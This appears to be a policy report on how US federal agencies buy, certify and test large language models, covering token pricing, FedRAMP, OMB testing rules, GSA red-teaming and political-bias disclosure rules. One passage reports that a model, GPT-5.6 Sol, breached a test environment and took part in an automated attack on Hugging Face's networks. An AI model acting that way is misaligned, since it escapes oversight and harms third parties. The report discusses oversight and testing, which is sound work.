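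The agency has no financial reason to notice the difference under the flat fee, but under token pricing its bill nearly quadruples, and 5% of the requests account for about three-quarters of it. Tracy Woo of the research firm Forrester, quoted in FedScoop, similarly wrote that a small group of power users can drive a disproportionate share of costs. Gartner, another research firm, complains that vendors aren't open about how they count and bill tokens, which makes costs hard to predict.

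Token pricing can cost an agency less than an ordinary licence. The fee that OpenAI is waiving, $15 per user per month, would have cost this agency $1.8 million a year, more than any of the token bills in the example. An agency whose staff seldom use the tool would save even more by paying only for use.

A larger discount doesn't always mean a lower price. A vendor with a $10 list price charges $5 after a 50% discount, while one with an $8 list price charges $4.80 after a 40% discount. Models also use different numbers of tokens to answer the same question. To compare costs properly, an agency would have to run its own questions through each model and divide each model's bill by the number of acceptable answers.

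Small services could still stay below the threshold. At the example's rates with 40% off, a query costs about half a cent, so $15,000 would pay for roughly 2.8 million queries, which could be enough for a modest public chatbot. Since neither token deal has a minimum order, a small agency might choose the model for such a service without seeking competing quotations.

GSA advises agencies to set limits on usage and review it regularly. That works well enough for an internal tool, but an agency running a public chatbot also has to decide what happens to people who ask a question after the money runs out.

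### Cheap trials or lock-in?

GSA and the vendors present the near-free offers as a way to experiment. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition, and called paying by use "the next logical step". OpenAI said the programme had helped agencies understand how the company's tools could support their staff. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected the trial period to help with pricing too, because vendors could base their renewal prices on measured use.

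Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, sees the same offers as a way for vendors to gain customers who will find it hard to leave. In a March 2026 paper quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, Tillipman argued that the real costs come later, as agencies grow dependent on a product and lose bargaining power. Tillipman also pointed out that the FAR warns against entry prices below cost. The paper advised agencies to secure good terms while the offers lasted, because "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal".

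Tillipman's concern about the deals is habit rather than technical restrictions. Staff build up projects and ways of working in one tool, and moving them is a nuisance. GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in and says agencies remain free to choose the products that suit them. Both can be right, since an agency may be legally free to switch but find it too disruptive.

The autumn 2026 renewals partly support both sides. ChatGPT and Claude went from a nominal fee to a real price, as Tillipman had expected. But OpenAI and Anthropic still offered large discounts, with no minimum spend. Agencies could have expected worse terms if they had been unable to switch vendors. They also had several cheap alternatives, which probably helped GSA in the negotiations.

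Gemini's price provides a rough test of lock-in. Until February 2027, an agency that pays for ChatGPT or Claude by the token can move its staff to Gemini for $0.47. If few agencies move, they may be staying out of habit or because they find the other models better. Agencies that compared the models on their own tasks could tell which reason applies.

The evidence about habit concerns staff tools. When an agency switches the model behind a public service, it instead has to rewrite the instructions that steer the model, repeat its tests and check that the answers haven't become worse. That work is easier to plan for than the habits of thousands of employees, particularly if the agency has kept its test questions.

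### Comparing models on USAi

In March 2025, GSA introduced GSAi, a chatbot for its own staff with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GSAi grew into USAi, a shared platform for trying models, which GSA opened to other agencies for free in August 2025. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said that month that GSA wanted to help other agencies "make better buying decisions".

Agencies can try models on USAi, which GSA describes as an "evaluation suite", without buying each one separately. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture work, said GSA handles the "boring" acquisition and testing work and spares agencies months of security approvals, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). Palmer is also standardising the platform's telemetry, which automatically records how people use the system and how it performs. If these records cover every model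 in the same way, agencies could use them to compare speed and cost, but not the quality of the answers.

In September 2026, GSA began charging for USAi. According to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026), agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use, and GSA didn't provide details when asked. Charging for a shared service is reasonable, but the timing gives agencies an odd incentive to choose a model without comparing it with others. An agency can give its whole staff Gemini for $0.47, but must pay a platform fee to compare Gemini with its rivals on USAi.

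## What does a FedRAMP authorization show about a model?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that agencies use for unclassified work. An authorization shows that a company has documented how its service protects government data and that reviewers have examined the evidence. It shows almost nothing about whether the model inside the service gives good answers. It still affects which models agencies choose, because an authorized service is much easier to adopt.

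FedRAMP now calls its own decisions "certifications" instead of "authorizations". According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people took "authorization" to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk of using a service. Each agency decides for itself whether to accept that risk.

### How the review works

The provider first sets the boundary of the review. According to Schellman, a firm that carries out assessments, the boundary includes everything likely to handle federal customer data or able to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For a hosted chatbot, that would normally include the servers running the model, the stored conversations and the login system. If the service relies on another company's product, FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the provider to document how and why it uses that product and what protects the data.

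FedRAMP documentation may help an agency find out whose model runs inside an application. According to FedRAMP's changelog, product pages on its public marketplace have had a tab for third-party resources since November 2, 2026. An application that sends federal data to another company's model should list that company's service there, but the listing may not include the model version.

The company then has to show that its protections work. Under Rev5, the older type of review, it works through a long list of security controls from a NIST catalogue, covering, for example, who can log in and how the company responds to an intrusion. An independent assessor tests the evidence, and FedRAMP expects assessors to challenge the company's claims and report disagreements plainly. After certification, the company must keep reporting on the service's security or lose its certification.

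Dudley and Burke (2026) reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* that FedRAMP had approved one of Microsoft's biggest cloud offerings even though the company couldn't fully explain how it protected sensitive data. Reviewers had complained in 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation". One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it gives agencies a reason to read the evidence as well as the certificate.

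### Low, Moderate and High

Agencies rate their own systems by the harm a security failure could cause. Under a federal standard called FIPS 199, they consider what would happen if information leaked, if someone altered it, or if the system became unavailable.

| Impact level | Harm from a failure | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | A chatbot that answers from published leaflets |
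| Moderate | Serious | A chatbot that reads individual benefit files |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | A system that holds law enforcement records |

According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, the highest of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system. A chatbot that uses only published leaflets has no confidential information to leak, but the agency might still rate the harm from altered information as serious if an intruder could replace the agency's phone number with a fraudster's. The whole system would then be Moderate.

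FedRAMP used to label cloud services Low, Moderate or High. In 2026 it replaced those labels with four classes. Class A is a new entry level, suitable for pilots and public information. Classes B, C and D correspond roughly to Low, Moderate and High.

A class measures how much evidence a company has committed to give its government customers. FedRAMP warns that the class doesn't measure how secure the service is, and that many companies with excellent security stop at Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones. So an agency can expect more evidence to check for a Class C chatbot than for a Class B one, but it can't conclude that the Class C chatbot is safer.

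### The agency's own decision

An agency must still complete its own authorization to operate for any system that uses a certified service. It rates its system, reads the company's evidence, configures the security settings and decides whether to add protections. An official then signs an authorization letter, and the agency sends FedRAMP a copy. Two agencies can reasonably reach different decisions about the same product if one wants to draft press releases with it and the other wants to process disability claims.

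FedRAMP (2026) doesn't let agencies demand more material from a certified provider unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies the programme. This limit probably applies only to security evidence, because the rule's heading refers to security requirements and OMB's AI memoranda separately tell agencies to obtain information about models. But a cautious official might read the rule literally and conclude that it could also stop the agency from requiring the results of a model's accuracy tests.

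The public can't easily find out which agencies have accepted a model's risks. In July 2026, FedRAMP stopped showing how many agencies had reused a certification. It also acknowledges that it lacks data on how widely agencies use the products, including ChatGPT, that it certified under its recent pilots.

### FedRAMP 20x and the priority track for AI

GSA announced a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Companies now demonstrate specific security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, with automated evidence where possible, instead of describing their protections in long documents. They also no longer need an agency sponsor. OpenAI had approached the US Agency for International Development for help with the old process, but the administration then closed most of that agency, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*.

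The first 20x pilot, for the Low level, drew 26 complete submissions. FedRAMP had finished reviewing 13 of them when the pilot ended in September 2025, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. FedRAMP's *Timeline* shows that a second pilot had produced eight Moderate authorizations from 14 submissions by March 2026.

On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP also began giving priority to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions for joining this track:

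- The product must have features that large organisations need, such as single sign-on and control over what each user can access.
- It must keep customers' data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data may leave the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five large agencies must want it, or the council of federal chief information officers must recommend it.
- Agencies must be able to buy it through the Multiple Award Schedule.
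- The company must be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

A model could satisfy all five conditions and still explain benefits badly. The demand condition also favours products that agencies already know, and the $1 offers that same month gave agencies a strong reason to ask for ChatGPT and Claude.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on the track, added on September 2, 2025, with a target of early November for a Low authorization. FedRAMP's marketplace lists the certification date as January 9, 2026, a little over four months later. A government shutdown kept FedRAMP from meeting companies for six weeks of that time. OpenAI (2026) announced the Moderate level on April 27, nearly eight months after ChatGPT joined the track.

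Perplexity was the first company to earn Class C certification under the full 20x rules rather than in a pilot (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Nearly 100 other products had begun the process by then.

| Product | Basis of certification | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | Own 20x pilot | Class C | Certified January 2026, Moderate since April 2026 |
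| Gemini for Government | Own 20x package | Class B | January 2026 |
| Gemini for Government | Part of Google Cloud | Class D | Google Cloud certified since December 2019 |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API | Full 20x | Class C | Announced by early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's own service | 20x | None yet | In progress in November 2026 |

### What the review leaves out

In security, "integrity" means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the data, not that a system's answers are accurate. Suppose a chatbot reads the correct rules but gives a widow the wrong deadline for a survivor's benefit. She may lose the money even though FedRAMP's three concerns are all satisfied: nothing has leaked, nobody has altered the data, and the service is running normally. A chatbot could also satisfy all three while giving harmful advice or treating some groups of claimants worse than others.

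Manipulation by users is only partly a FedRAMP concern. Tricking a chatbot into revealing someone else's file breaches confidentiality, which FedRAMP is meant to protect, but tricking it into promising a payment that the rules don't allow may not breach anything. An agency needs to try both kinds of attack on its own service, because good access controls don't show how the model responds to a cleverly worded request.

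In a draft of its framework for prioritising new technology, FedRAMP said it might also request performance metrics or policies on responsible use. The same draft left agencies to evaluate products on "a far broader set of criteria" than security. According to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024), the framework was expected to cover up to twelve AI services at first. FedRAMP removed it from its website in January 2025, after an executive order, and the AI conditions it adopted that August don't mention performance.

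An overlay, which adapts the standard list of controls to a particular technology, could fill some of the gap. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of overlays for securing AI systems. FedRAMP's changelog up to mid-November 2026 doesn't show that it has adopted any AI overlay, for either security or model behaviour.

### New models under an existing certification

A FedRAMP certification covers a cloud service, and the provider can add models to that service later. When OpenAI reached the Moderate level in April 2026, its most powerful model for agencies was GPT-5.5. It released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9 and to federal customers a day later, under the certification it already had, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026).

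One of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been involved in an automated attack on the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after a breach from a test environment. By late July, Sol was available to staff across the Department of Health and Human Services. The department couldn't have learned from OpenAI's certification whether Sol was safe for office work, though the attack doesn't show that it was unsafe.

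Under the old rules, described in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, agency officials had to review and approve adding a model to an approved AI service. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) only requires the provider to notify its customers within ten business days after the change, as long as the change doesn't expose federal data to new services. The provider must give at least 30 business days' notice before adding an AI feature that would train on federal data or send it to another company.

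FedRAMP had a good reason to drop the approvals. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) explains that the approvals encouraged companies to build separate government versions of their products, which could leave agencies with older software. But being notified after a change is of little use to an agency whose public chatbot switches to the new model automatically. Such an agency needs a contract that lets it stay on the old version until it has repeated its tests.

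### Why large cloud companies have a head start

A model can reach agencies sooner if the service offering it runs inside a cloud that FedRAMP has already certified. The service takes on the cloud's existing protections, such as the security of the data centre and the network, which is called inheritance. The provider still has to address the security of whatever the service adds.

Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists Gemini for Government at High as part of Google's wider cloud, but only at Low under the product's own 20x package. The Low certification covers publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity, and Google Cloud refers agencies with more sensitive data to separate deployment instructions. An agency that looked only at the Low listing might wrongly rule Gemini out.

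Anthropic doesn't own a large government cloud, but it has reached agencies through other companies' clouds. According to MeriTalk, GSA announced in August 2025 that Claude for Government supported FedRAMP High workloads. More than a year later, FedScoop found that Anthropic's own FedRAMP 20x certification was still in progress.

In October 2025, an agency that wanted a chatbot to read benefit files could use a model in a certified cloud straight away, but ChatGPT bought directly from OpenAI was still under review. A small developer with no cloud partner would have been even further from authorization, however well its model answered the agency's questions. The agency would probably have chosen from the models its existing cloud company offered.

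Agencies that buy through a cloud company aren't always limited to its own models. According to a guide by Precision Federal, Amazon's government cloud offers Claude and some models from Meta and Mistral, but new versions arrive weeks to months after their commercial release. If so, agencies that buy this way get easier security approval but may have to use older models, whereas OpenAI's direct customers waited one day for GPT-5.6.

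FedRAMP 20x has narrowed the large clouds' advantage at Moderate, where OpenAI and Perplexity now have their own certifications. The large clouds keep their advantage for High systems because no product has yet earned Class D through 20x. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot that class in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027.

The case for reviewing security early is strong. An agency shouldn't test a model on real claimants' files before it knows where those files will go, and a shared review saves dozens of agencies from repeating the same work. But early review does harm when an agency treats the list of certified services as a ranking, or stops looking once it finds one that qualifies.

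FedRAMP considers Class A certification adequate for pilots and testing, and recommends a limit of 12 months unless the company is seeking a higher class. An agency could use that time to test a newcomer's model against those its cloud company already offers, on invented cases that contain no personal data. If the newcomer's model did better, the agency would have a reason to wait for it to get Class C certification.

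## What testing is required before the public uses the service?

OMB memorandum M-25-21 comes closest among federal rules to requiring agencies to check whether a chatbot gives people the right answers, which they can't learn from a security review. It requires agencies to test AI before launch if the use is high-impact, and each agency decides which of its uses qualify.

AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights, their safety, or their access to housing, credit, jobs or critical government services. OMB also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, screening applicants for federal jobs, and deciding who gets or keeps a federal benefit. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition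 must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time.

### The seven minimum practices

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put seven practices in place for every high-impact use.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks | The test questions and the pass mark |
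| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on rights; get an independent internal review; have an official sign for the risk | How much risk is acceptable |
| Monitoring | Keep testing, and have people review the system periodically, where feasible | How often |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who operate the AI | The content and schedule |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe when practicable | Which outputs a person checks |
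| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Whether its existing appeals process will do |
| Public feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | How to collect the comments |

If a high-impact use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must safely stop using the AI. Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that this rule survived the change of administration. (Friedler had contributed to the Biden-era version.) But Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that agencies no longer have to give the public a plain-language notice about these systems or let people opt out of them.

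The impact assessment is the document most relevant to choosing a model, because it must cover the model's capability. But OMB asks agencies to compare the AI with their existing process, and doesn't ask them to compare it with other models.

Human oversight also depends on having enough staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an IT official at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) making this point. An agency short of staff may therefore need a more reliable model than an agency whose employees can check every answer.

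### Testing a model from the outside

An agency that can't inspect a model can still ask the service questions and study its answers. OMB also lets the agency give test data to the vendor and get back the results.

To test a benefits chatbot, staff might collect several hundred real questions from the public, remove personal details, and write down the correct answer to each along with the rule it comes from. They would add questions that are vague, misspelled or in Spanish, some that the chatbot should decline, and some attempts to trick it. They would then try each one several times on the finished service, with the agency's documents and instructions in place, because the answers can vary. Experts would mark the results and count dangerous mistakes, such as a wrong deadline, separately from trivial ones.

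An agency needs to test a model on many questions to show that it rarely fails. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). So a chatbot that gets 300 out of 300 questions right might still be wrong 1% of the time, which would mean 10,000 wrong answers a year for a service that handles a million questions a year. Comparing models can take even more questions. An agency could need more than 1,000 for each model to tell one that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 93% of the time.

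Letting the vendor run the tests is less work for the agency, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule in M-25-22, the memorandum on buying AI, that vendors shouldn't see an agency's own test data. An agency can follow both M-25-22 and M-25-21 by giving the vendor one set of questions and keeping another private. The private set also helps the agency check whether the vendor trained its model on the first set, a check that M-25-21 encourages.

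Test results also apply only to the version of the model that was tested. The impact assessment must include plans to reassess the system after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. An agency can't know whether a new model version does that unless it repeats at least some of its tests. Agencies may struggle to keep this up. Officials at five of them told GAO that early testing and continuous evaluation was one of the main challenges in buying AI.

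### New York City's MyCity chatbot

Even simple outside testing can find serious problems. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a technology news site, asked New York City's MyCity chatbot ordinary questions about running a business and got answers that would have led people to break the law.

The city had launched the chatbot in October 2023 to help people start and run businesses. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and was supposed to draw on the city's published information. Azure offers many models, so the platform's name doesn't identify which one generated the answers.

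New York City's chatbot incorrectly answered that landlords didn't have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but defended putting the chatbot into use and fixing it along the way. The city kept it online and strengthened the warnings, telling users not to treat its answers as legal advice, even though business owners came to the city website to find out what the law is.

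In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a plan to shut the chatbot down to save money, saying that it was practically unusable.

It isn't clear how much the model contributed to these errors, but the city didn't need to know the cause to find them. A few dozen test questions from the departments that enforce these laws would probably have revealed them.

M-25-21 covers only federal agencies, so it didn't apply to MyCity. A federal chatbot with the same faults might escape its testing requirement too.

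### Would a benefits chatbot count as high-impact?

Suppose an agency buys a tool that reads disability claims and scores each one on how likely it is to qualify. Staff approve most of the high-scoring claims and send the low-scoring ones for a stricter review. The score largely determines what happens to a claim, and deciding benefit claims is on OMB's list. OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the agency should treat the tool as high-impact and test it before launch, even if an employee always makes the final decision.

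Suppose the agency also puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about the same benefit. The chatbot wrongly tells a man that he earns too much to qualify, so he never applies. He may lose as much money as he would have lost through a bad score. But OMB's list covers AI that is a principal basis for "an agency decision or action", and the only decision here was the man's own decision not to apply.

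There is also a reasonable argument that the chatbot is high-impact, because OMB's general definition doesn't specify whose decision counts, and the list includes people's "ability to apply for" critical benefits. The argument is stronger if the chatbot fills in the application form, or if the agency closes the phone line people used to call. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) classed its call-centre voice bot as high-impact. Still, an agency in a hurry could defend leaving its chatbot out of the high-impact category. It would then have only the weaker duty in M-25-22 to test products before awarding a contract, "to the greatest extent practicable".

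Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the federal AI inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that "principal basis" was "extremely narrow as a definition". In the same article, Friedler objected that AI usually informs a person who then decides, so it can be very hard to say whether it was the principal basis for the decision. It would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. OMB's own explanation of AI risk includes AI that "merely informs" a decision, but the testing duty doesn't cover such AI.

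The Biden-era memorandum used broader wording. Its definitions also included "principal basis", but its list of presumed uses covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the higher-risk category, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency said it made the change because the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Agencies moved eight other uses into the higher-risk category.

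Agencies and inspectors general, their internal watchdogs, have disagreed about whether a system is high-impact. The Small Business Administration paid the data company Palantir $300,000 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact even though it could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general disagreed and seems to have the better case, because OMB's list includes both loans and fraud detection. The agency has since agreed to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

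VA classified its clinical tools inconsistently. It classed Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts clinical notes, as high-impact, but not VA GPT or Microsoft's Copilot Chat, two general chatbots that staff also used to draft notes and summarise patients' care. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports that VA's leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for checking the output. The inspectors called the comparison "flawed" because generative AI synthesises information, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. VA agreed to evaluate whether the chatbots are high-impact.

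This matters for model choice because a specialised medical tool and a general assistant that doctors use for the same task can run on the same underlying technology. The vendor has to get the specialised tool through testing, but the general assistant may not have to pass the same tests. If it doesn't, the assistant is easier to launch even though the agency has tested it less.

The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, has also encouraged a narrow reading of the high-impact category. In August 2026 it advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list, so this advice depends on treating the AI as support for a decision rather than its principal basis.

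### Pilots and waivers

An agency can also avoid the minimum practices by running a high-impact use as a pilot. OMB requires that the pilot be limited in scale and duration, that the chief AI officer certify it, that people be able to opt in or out when possible, and that the agency still apply the minimum practices where practicable. Langevin points out that the Biden-era memorandum had no such exemption.

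Allowing pilots makes sense because some problems appear only when real people use a service. But OMB doesn't say how many users or months count as "limited". MyCity was online for more than two years, and the city still called it a test version when it was giving illegal advice. A federal agency could run a similar chatbot for a long time before anyone could be sure it was no longer a pilot.

The public also learns less about pilots. OMB's instructions require agencies to answer the inventory's risk questions only for high-impact uses that they have fully deployed. Brookings found that, among uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% were still in the pilot stage or earlier.

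The chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a specific system after finding, in writing, that following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary with the reasons, and confirm each year that the waiver is still valid.

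Agencies have rarely used waivers. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with one in April 2026, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. But the department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need the waiver. Officials probably have little reason to seek a waiver, which requires an annual review and a public explanation, if they can call a system a pilot or decide that it isn't high-impact.

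### Compliance since April 2026

Agencies had plenty of time to prepare. Many of the requirements date from March 2024. MeriTalk reported that by the end of that year, agencies had obtained extensions of up to a year for 206 of the 227 higher-risk uses they had identified. M-25-21 then gave them another year.

After the April 3 deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and checked their inventories. Some of the results were as follows.

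| Agency | High-impact uses after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the risk fields for all 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to development or retired them |
| Labor | One use; said it had paused or ended anything that didn't comply |
| NASA | One use; independent review unfinished and monitoring still in development |
| State | Two uses with no information about appeals; a third retired |
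| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed use that didn't yet meet every requirement; another reclassified as not high-impact |
| Energy | Two Copilot products reclassified as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No public update |

Homeland Security's missing update is particularly worrying because the department's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by photographing them. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

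Brookings found in April that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses across the government lacked some of the required information about risk. This doesn't mean those uses were unsafe or untested, since an agency may have done the work and failed to report it, and several agencies were still updating their inventories around that time. But people outside an agency can't tell whether it skipped the work or only failed to report it.

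Even a complete entry reveals little about a model. On OMB's form, an agency chooses from set answers to report whether it tested the system before launch. It doesn't have to provide the test questions, the error rate or the names of any other models it tried. VA could complete the fields for all 90 uses without telling veterans how often any of them is wrong.

According to FedScoop, agencies decided after review that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, about one for every four they kept in the category. The inventory also leaves out some systems. GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service had omitted several AI tools that its contractors supplied to help build criminal cases.

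The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined eight AI uses that looked likely to be high-impact. The department hadn't carried out or documented the reviews it needed to classify them. The inspectors also found that 73 of the 82 AI uses in operation had no authorization to operate. They blamed a process that prioritized adopting AI over controlling it.

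USDA agreed to fix these problems and promised, among other things, a checklist for every IT purchase. The checklist would identify any AI in the product and confirm that someone had decided whether the use was high-impact. The chief AI officer or a delegate would then approve or reject the purchase. USDA expected to have the checklist by the end of June 2026. If it works, officials will know before they buy a model whether they need to test it.

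### How GSA tests model families

GSA does some testing centrally for its shared platform, USAi. Its AI safety team evaluates models by family (related models from one developer), GSA chief AI officer Zach Whitman told FedScoop in an August 2025 interview (*Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*).

The team measures how well a model performs, how well it withstands attacks and whether it produces hate speech. Much of this is red-teaming. The testers try the model without a system prompt (the standing instructions that steer it), then with a normal one, and then with a "negative" one, presumably written to bring out bad behaviour. This is sensible because a model may behave well only when instructed to.

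Whitman said GSA approves model families that pass its sets of tests, and that the results go to a safety board, which considers whether a family meets its standards. He didn't give a pass mark, so it is unclear whether a model can fail one test and make up for it on another, or how much discretion the board has.

The public can't see the test results, though FedScoop found what appeared to be one of the team's tools on GSA's public code page, with a guide that mentions testing for toxicity and misinformation. GSA didn't answer when asked whether it tests models for spreading misinformation. Unless GSA shares the scores privately, other agencies can't use them to choose between two approved model families.

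Approving a whole family of models saves time, but a small, cheap model may make more mistakes than the large one sold under the same brand. A public chatbot with millions of users is likely to run on the cheap one. GSA's tests are also general, so a model that resists attacks and never produces hate speech could still get the rules on survivors' benefits wrong.

GSA's approval determines which models it offers on its own platform. OMB doesn't require other agencies to get that approval before they buy a model elsewhere. Within GSA, the safety team separately reviews uses that may be high-impact and works out how to make them comply, according to Langevin.

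### CAISI and access before release

CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, evaluates the most advanced models, sometimes before public release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and do related research.

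CAISI's director, Chris Fall, described the purpose as understanding frontier AI and its implications for national security. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack matters a great deal for that purpose but has little to do with how well the model explains a government benefit. CAISI's separate agreement with GSA to develop evaluations of models in real government work is more relevant to choosing a model for a public service.

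An executive order in June 2026 went further and called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the government had created a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

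Neither CAISI testing nor early access under the order is formally required before a civilian agency buys a model. OMB's memoranda on using and buying AI don't require an agency to choose a model that CAISI has tested, or to ask for the results if it has. An agency can therefore buy from a company that has no agreement with CAISI, as long as the purchase meets the ordinary purchasing and security rules. If the agency decides that its chatbot isn't high-impact, the only test of its answers before launch may be whatever the agency found practicable when it awarded the contract.

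## How do US agencies check a model for political bias?

Federal rules on political bias apply more widely than the testing rules for high-impact AI, covering nearly every LLM an agency buys. An agency can meet the bias rules largely by asking the vendor for documents. It doesn't have to run its own bias test, and the rules don't set a score that a model must reach.

### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

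In Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, President Trump told agency heads to buy only LLMs developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). This principle also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find them.

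The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives three examples of the problem it addresses. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A third answered that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples involve images, although the order covers models that produce text.

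The ban on partisan judgments covers only intentional ones, so a political lean that a model picked up from its training text wouldn't breach it. Trump also told OMB to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. OMB restated the neutrality principle in its memorandum M-26-04 but left out the words "such as DEI".

### What agencies ask vendors for

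Under M-26-04, every solicitation for an LLM must request four things:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarises such things as the training process, the known risks and the model's benchmark scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

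Many developers already publish at least some of this, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). A vendor could supply all four without ever testing its model for political bias.

An agency may ask for more, and OMB notes that it may need to when the public will use the model.

| Subject | What the agency may request |
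|---|---|
| Training and operation | System prompts, especially for contested questions; what the filters block; red-teaming for bias; any training done abroad; changes made to satisfy foreign regulators |
| Test results | Bias tests and the methods behind them; benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy |
| Controls for the agency | Ways to add its own instructions; tools for comparing models; features that cite sources |
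| Changes by an intermediary | Filters, system prompts or further training that a vendor added to another company's model |

OMB doesn't explain what an agency should do with the answers. For example, a developer might disclose that it changed its model to comply with a European law, but the memorandum doesn't make that a reason to reject the model.

Agencies must also request information about LLMs inside other software they buy. The memorandum exempts national security systems and models under a free, open-source licence, although agencies should still check the open-source models before using them.

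OMB recommends labelling these requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which records that compliance is a condition of winning the contract and getting paid. Crowell & Moring warns that a noncompliant vendor risks termination, a ban from future contracts, or liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. Under Trump's order, a vendor that has had reasonable time to fix the problem and still loses its contract for noncompliance must pay the cost of removing its model.

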